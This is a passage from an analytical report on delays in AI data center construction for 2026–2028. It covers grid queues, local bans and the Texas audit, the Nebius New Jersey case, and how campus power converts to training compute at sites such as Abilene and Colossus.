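The other part of the rebuttal is that SemiAnalysis's forecast for the end of 2026 has barely moved. A stable forecast can still be wrong, and the total can hide delays, because newly added projects can offset those that fall behind. Still, the six months included half of 2026. If many serious projects had slipped into 2027, a firm that keeps reviewing satellite images of them should have had to cut its total.

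A full count of the capacity that opened in 2026 would help settle the firms' disagreement, but the year is not over. The capacity that has opened so far doesn't rule out many delays. All five of Epoch AI's forecasts for campuses passing 1 GW in 2026 were too early, so Sightline could be wrong about the amount of construction and still right that much of it is late.

The forecasts for 2027 are further apart. In October, *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) predicted that the world would add over 50 GW in 2027. Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter had guessed about 25 GW. SemiAnalysis cites 40 campuses in an advanced stage of construction, where more than 24 GW is due in 2027. If they open on time, those campuses alone would nearly match Gerstner's figure for the whole world.

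But SemiAnalysis's forecast also includes projects that nobody has started. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports that roughly three quarters of the 33.8 GW due in 2027 in its top 20 US states was under construction at the beginning of November 2026. The remaining 8 GW or so had at most 14 months left until the end of 2027. Building typically takes 12 to 18 months, so much of it will probably be late.

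Even firms that screen out weak projects disagree about the next few years. Synergy counts 45 GW in the whole US pipeline, while SemiAnalysis expects 62.2 GW of net US additions in 2028 alone, most of which has not started construction. EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (2026) gives a long-run figure, the most useful kind here, but does not name the estimate's source, so the 35% deserves little weight.

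### Why grid queues overstate demand

The largest numbers come from large-load queues, the lists of requests from big electricity users to connect to a grid. By April 2026, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had requests for more than 410 GW, over 87% of it for data centers. The highest demand ever recorded in Texas is about 85 GW.

Some of the pipeline will never be built because developers apply at several sites while they decide where to build, as EconoTimes notes. A company that wants one 1 GW campus and applies in four places adds 4 GW to the queue, and at least 3 GW of that will never be built. Applying is also cheap. In Texas, Senate Bill 6 now requires applicants to prove they control the site, pay a study fee of at least $100,000, and accept rules for cutting power use when the grid is short. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that speculative applications slowed after that. But the minimum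 fee is still only about 0.001% of the cost of a 1 GW campus, which is around $10 billion for the building without chips.

SemiAnalysis considers 311 GW of the Texas data center requests to be "phantom" demand. If data centers account for about 357 GW of the queue, that leaves roughly 46 GW, or 13%, which would still be more than half of the state's peak demand. Queues for the whole United States passed half a terawatt in December 2025 and a full terawatt by June 2026, growing much faster than anyone can build.

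### Which projects are serious

SemiAnalysis counts a project as serious if it has at least two of land, power and permits, and most of these requests fail that test. An applicant with only an option on a field fails it. A 400 MW campus in Texas also failed it. APR Energy announced the campus in June 2025, with a first phase due in early 2026, while the company was still looking for a developer and customers.

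The test is better at predicting whether a project will go ahead than when it will open. Meta's Hyperion passes the test, but its finished buildings may stand idle until the end of 2028.

SynMax uses land clearing as its signal that a project is going ahead, and writes in *The Megawatt Is the Bottleneck* that it has "never seen a project cancelled" after that point. This is plausible, since an owner who pays for earthworks has usually already paid for land and permits. But SynMax has a commercial interest in the signal because it sells the dashboard that tracks land clearing. Most gigawatt campuses are also so new that few have had time to fail. Finally, the record comes from a boom, with a vacancy rate of only 1.4% in the main US markets in mid-2026 (Vincent 2026, *CBRE*). Owners might abandon cleared sites if demand fell.

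Land clearing is also weak evidence of a campus's full size. In early April 2026, SynMax saw six cleared plots at the ten-building Stargate Shackelford site, and only one showed signs of building work. OpenAI and Oracle told the Financial Times that their projects were on schedule, but Epoch AI's forecast of August 2027 for the first building supports SynMax's view.

### A delay step by step: Nebius in New Jersey

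The New Jersey site that DataOne is building for Nebius is meant to reach 300 MW. DataOne, which had never built a data center in the United States, set its targets in March 2025. SemiAnalysis estimated the dates in the third column, largely from the cooling equipment visible from above.

| Capacity | Promised | Reached | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | July 2025 | About October 2025 | About 3 months |
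| 50 MW | September 2025 | January or February 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| 100 MW | End of 2025 | Only about 25 MW running in mid-December | Target missed |

DataOne planned to save time by using precast concrete and factory-made sections, and the shell went up very fast. Late deliveries from a few suppliers then added two months, and the mechanical and electrical equipment took much longer to install than the shell took to build. In September, DataOne promised imminent delivery of the 50 MW building, but the chillers going onto the roof were only enough for half of it.

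At the end of 2025 the site therefore had about a quarter of the promised capacity. Nobody had canceled any of the project, and SemiAnalysis considers 10 to 11 months for a 50 MW building very fast by industry standards, but the promise was unrealistic. A project like this can miss its due date and still be completed a few months later, so the share of capacity that opens on time will be much lower than the share that ever opens.

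### What causes the delays

**Equipment.** Most critical electrical items take more than a year to arrive, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. The tap-changer bushing, a small part of large transformers, takes three to five years, and a missing one can delay a site's whole high-voltage system. Hyperscalers order early and pay deposits to hold their place in the queue, which leaves smaller developers further back.

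Construction executives report shortages of electricians and pipe fitters. These shortages will be hard to fix quickly because, as MEED notes, nearly one in five American electricians is 55 or older.

In several metropolitan areas, a grid connection now takes seven to ten years. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) describes developers planning their own gas plants to avoid the wait. In Currence's data, projects that use on-site power, alone or with grid power, make up under 10% of announced sites but nearly half of announced capacity. On-site power can also be delayed, as Tom's Hardware reports that turbines ordered in 2025 will arrive between 2028 and 2030.

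A single project often has several of these problems. Core Scientific, which was building a site in Denton, Texas, for CoreWeave, promised 250 MW by the end of 2025. It blamed delays on permits, a redesign for Nvidia's GB200 chips, weather and construction problems. In late October, satellite images showed that several buildings still had no chillers.

### Local bans and the November 2026 elections

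Local opposition has grown quickly. In May 2026, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cited a count of more than 54 temporary local bans on new data centers. By October there were over 300, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The two counts may use different definitions.

In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues dismissed the bans because they covered places where companies planned little capacity. Four Indiana counties with bans had no data centers, and Maine, where the governor vetoed a statewide ban, had less than 5 MW planned. That argument no longer held by October, when SemiAnalysis itself counted about 21 GW of planned capacity in areas with bans. It still expected the bans to delay only about 2.3 GW, at three projects, because most of the others already had the necessary protection or would not need the affected approval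 until the ban had expired. The estimate had been 1.5 GW in September.

SemiAnalysis's October figure leaves out Texas, where the most serious restrictions were in force. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centers seeking a grid connection and halted approvals until it was finished (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The audit covers up to 300 projects, and BloombergNEF estimates that it could delay 49.8 GW of capacity (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). On September 21, the state's environmental regulator also froze its permits, which stopped developers from avoiding the grid by building their own power plants. Barkin and colleagues called a long freeze the biggest risk to their US forecast. Texas accounts for close to 30% of the capacity they expect the country to add in 2028, or about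 18 GW.

Bans have also reached places where companies build many data centers. DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* carries a September headline about a vote to pause new applications in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest data center cluster.

The elections of November 3 made the outlook for 2028 worse. Two days earlier, Barkin and colleagues had estimated that states with governors who wanted a pause would have about 30 GW of the capacity planned for 2028 if every pro-pause candidate won, and 5.7 GW if the less restrictive candidate won each race. The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry* then listed 12 states where the winning or leading candidate had called for a pause, including Texas, Georgia, Michigan, Ohio and Oregon. With Texas on the list, the outcome is much nearer to 30 GW than to 5.7 GW. Not all of the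 capacity in these states will be late, since projects that already have their permits can continue.

For 2027, SemiAnalysis's view still looks sound, because a pause on new permits has little effect on a campus that is already half built. The outlook for 2028 depends heavily on Texas. State regulators had resumed reviewing data center permits by November 18 (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). But Abbott is leaving office, and Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate, campaigned on a moratorium until the legislature passes new rules. The legislature's next regular session runs from January 12 to May 31, 2027, so a new freeze could last into the summer, when builders would need to start work on many of the sites due in 2028.

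## How much training compute a gigawatt yields

Megawatts are a poor guide to how much training a finished campus can support. New Carlisle has about 200 MW more IT power than Stargate Abilene, yet Epoch AI lists 818,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle and 1,019,000 at Abilene, because New Carlisle's Amazon Trainium2 chips do less work per watt than Abilene's newer Nvidia chips. Both figures are upper limits on the compute available for training, since some of the chips may not be installed yet and many of the others serve customers instead.

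Getting from an announcement to training compute takes six factors:

Training compute (H100e) = announced facility power × share energized ÷ peak PUE × H100e per MW of IT power × share of chips installed × share used for training

Abilene is the best campus to try this on, because Oracle and Crusoe have both published figures for it.

| Factor | Abilene, end of November 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
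| Announced facility power | 1,176 MW (announced as 1.2 GW) | Company figure, which Epoch AI checked against other evidence |
| Share energized | 100% | Estimate from satellite images and typical building times |
| Peak PUE | 1.427 | Epoch AI's facility power divided by its IT power |
| H100e per MW of IT power | 1,237 | Data sheets, for the chips Epoch AI believes are there |
| Share of chips installed | 75–100% | Oracle has confirmed six of the eight buildings |
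| Share used for training | About 50% | A guess, from OpenAI's company-wide split in 2025 |

With every chip installed, the result is:

1,176 × 100% ÷ 1.427 × 1,237 × 100% × 50% ≈ 510,000 H100e

The first four factors multiply to Epoch AI's 1,019,000 H100e. The last two are the least certain, and the next table varies them. "Training" can mean all research and development (R&D), including experiments, or only the final run that produces a released model. Epoch AI found that final runs took a small share of R&D compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. The 10% row assumes this share is one fifth, which is only an illustration.

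| Share used for training | 75% of chips installed | 100% of chips installed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (final runs only) | 76,000 H100e | 102,000 H100e |
| 50% (all R&D) | 382,000 H100e | 510,000 H100e |
| 100% (no customers served) | 764,000 H100e | 1,019,000 H100e |

The highest result is 13 times the lowest, and nearly all of that difference depends on how OpenAI uses the site. Whether the last two buildings have working chips changes the result by only a third.

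### Compute per megawatt

The fourth factor depends mainly on the age of the chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 needs 1,453 watts of IT power, or 688 H100e per megawatt. A GB200 processor needs 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s, so it provides 1,210 H100e per megawatt, compared with 754 for Trainium2.

| Site | H100e | IT power | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
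| Colossus 1 | 276,000 | 340 MW | 812 |
| Google Omaha, now | 199,000 | 237 MW | 840 |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 1,175 |
| Google Omaha, 2028 (projected) | 904,000 | 395 MW | 2,289 |
| Stargate Shackelford, 2028 (projected) | 3,623,000 | 1,400 MW | 2,588 |

Colossus 1, the older of SpaceXAI's two Memphis sites, contains both generations of chip. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists 200,000 H100 and H200 chips on 278 MW. In July 2025 the company added 30,000 newer B200s, which provide as much compute as 76,000 H100s and use 62 MW. The B200s now supply 28% of the site's compute with 18% of its power.

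A newer chip does not always yield more compute per gigawatt. In Epoch AI's records for Colossus 2, 110,000 GB300 processors are equivalent to 278,000 H100e, the same as 110,000 of the older GB200s, but the GB300 servers draw about 6% more power per processor.

Epoch AI tested the conversion from power to compute on OpenAI's whole fleet. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 GW for the end of 2025, which converts to 1.74 million H100e. A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending and the rental price of chips, gives 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000. An error of that size would matter for a single campus, but it is much smaller than the uncertainty about how the compute is used.

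The projections for 2028 are much less certain. Epoch AI expects IT power at Omaha to grow by a factor of 1.7 and compute by a factor of 4.5. Each of the five buildings has 79 MW, but the first holds 40,000 H100e and the fifth should hold 401,000. That tenfold gain depends on chips that Google has yet to install anywhere on the site.

### What a late gigawatt gains and loses

If those projections are roughly right, a gigawatt that opens late will provide more compute than if it had opened on time, and should cost about the same. Epoch AI estimates that servers and network equipment cost $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, whatever the chip generation, because the price of AI chips per watt has hardly changed.

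Suppose one gigawatt of IT power opens in November 2026 with Abilene's 1,237 H100e per megawatt, and another opens two years later with Shackelford's 2,588. By November 2028, the first site has supplied about 2.5 million H100e-years (1.237 million × 2). The second then supplies 1.35 million more H100e-years per year than the first, so its total catches up after another 1.8 years, in about September 2030. If the first site's owner replaces its chips in the meantime, the second takes longer to catch up or never does.

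The gain also disappears if the owner has already bought the chips and is keeping them in storage. Finished buildings that stand idle, as Meta's may at Hyperion, also tie up the owner's money. Epoch AI estimates in its cost model that construction, land and utility works cost $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

### From a finished building to running chips

Oracle began delivering racks to the first building at Abilene in June 2025, when it looked nearly finished from above. Epoch AI estimates that the building became fully operational around September 26, allowing three months to bring 50,000 processors into use. On September 30, Crusoe announced that the two-building first phase was "live". But a satellite image from four days earlier showed trucks and construction equipment around the second building, and Epoch AI dates its full operation to December 24. If that is right, the announcement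 came almost three months before the second building was fully operational.

Cooling can also be ready before the power or the money. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports 119 chillers at the site on August 22, 2025, enough to cool about 200 MW. Epoch AI dates the first cluster there to October 19, after workers had connected the gas turbines. xAI had an allocation of Nvidia chips for a much larger expansion but still had to raise the money to pay for them.

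For OpenAI's fleet, Epoch AI assumes that 1.5 to 6 months pass between Nvidia's sale of a chip and its first use, with a middle value of 3 months. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. If purchases grow smoothly at that rate, a 3-month lag means about 29% of all the chips bought so far are not yet running (1 − 4^(−1/4)).

Chips that are already running can also go offline. Epoch AI cut its estimate for Colossus 1 from 276,000 to 209,000 H100 equivalents in September 2025, while xAI was replacing chillers with cooling towers, and restored the estimate in November.

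Even chips in use run below their peak speed, because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. The share of peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations is called "model FLOP utilization". It tends to be lower in experiments than in final training runs, which engineers tune to keep the hardware busy. An even split of spending would therefore yield fewer operations for experiments than for final training runs.

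As an illustration, suppose OpenAI used all of Abilene for one 90-day run (7.776 million seconds) at 40% utilization:

1,019,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁷ operations

At 20% utilization the total would be half that, from the same building and the same electricity.

### Training, experiments and customers

OpenAI provides the best evidence on how a leading developer divides its compute. Epoch AI cites press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1 billion on research compute, and $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models for users) in 2024. R&D therefore took about 69%, though the research figure spreads costs over several years. By 2025 the split between R&D and inference was roughly even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If inference has kept growing faster than R&D, the 50% in the Abilene calculation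 is already too high for late 2026. Anthropic, however, still spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training.

These are company-wide averages, and a single site may differ greatly. Colossus 1 began as a training cluster, and in September 2025 Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues still described it as the largest single working cluster outside Google. In May 2026 Anthropic took over all of its capacity, more than 300 MW and 220,000 chips. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* describes the purpose as adding capacity for paying subscribers, and the company doubled some usage limits the same day.

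Anthropic called this "new capacity", but it was new only to Anthropic, since the chips had already been running for most of a year or longer. Adding up companies' compute deals to estimate construction would count Colossus 1 twice. The deal may also have increased Anthropic's training without any training runs in Memphis, if it freed chips elsewhere that had been serving subscribers.

Colossus 2's three users are SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Epoch AI notes that how users split a site's compute is often secret. Some buildings on an AI campus may not be for AI. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI took an industry expert's advice in April 2026 and removed five ordinary data centers and a tent from its entry for Meta's Prometheus. This cut the campus's projected compute from 1.2 to 1.0 million H100e.

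For a gigawatt with no known tenant, the training share is probably well below 50%. Epoch AI's middle estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI at the end of 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100e, about 30% of the 20.2 million sold worldwide by then. The five labs' share of the compute already running was larger, though Epoch AI thinks it was still under half. If all five divided their compute as OpenAI did, their R&D used between 15% and 25% of the world's AI compute. The rest served users, ran other products such as recommendation systems, or belonged to smaller developers.

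A site's largest training run can also use less or more compute than the site has. The owner may divide the site into several clusters, even if a network connects all the servers. Or a developer may train one model across several campuses, which would make the size of each campus less important. Epoch AI calls this uncommon and says that developers have demonstrated it only below the largest scale. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues call Google the "master of multi-datacenter-training", but the public part of their article gives no figures for the size of such runs.

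### The record for the largest site

Despite the delays, the largest sites have grown fast. In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that the record for compute at a single site had grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. In September Epoch AI found that the record for IT power had grown 2.3-fold a year, doubling every ten months. Dividing the first rate by the second suggests that compute per megawatt at the largest sites grew about 1.4-fold a year.

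Both trends come from few data points, with ten records for compute and six for power. When Epoch AI added random errors to the data, the growth rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year for compute and from 1.5 to 2.9 for power. Newer data fit the compute trend well. Extending that trend to the end of November 2026 gives roughly 1.5 million H100e, and Colossus 2 had 1,475,000.

The compute record can keep growing even if most campuses run late, because only one site has to be ready. Since 2025, New Carlisle, Fairwater Atlanta, Prometheus and Colossus 2 have each held the record. The trend is therefore good evidence that the industry can keep building larger sites, but it is little help in predicting whether any particular campus will open on time.

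A site that opens a year late has about 1.4 times the compute it would have had on time, because its chips are newer. But the largest site's compute grows 3.3 times over that year, so the late site's compute relative to the largest is only about 43% of what it would have been on time.

Growth looks slower over the next two years. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected QTS's campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and Meta's Hyperion to then bring compute back to trend, projecting 3.5 million H100e at Cedar Rapids in November 2027 and 3.7 million at Hyperion in January 2028. Epoch AI now expects no computing at Hyperion before the end of 2028, so the return to trend depends on Cedar Rapids.

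The three record sites that Epoch AI projected for 2028 had only about half the power that the trend predicts. When a curve is fitted to past and projected records together, growth slows to 1.5 times a year after the last measured point, or a doubling every 20 months. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence of a slowdown. But most gigawatt campuses take so long to build that any site that will break the record by mid-2028 should probably already be visible from above.
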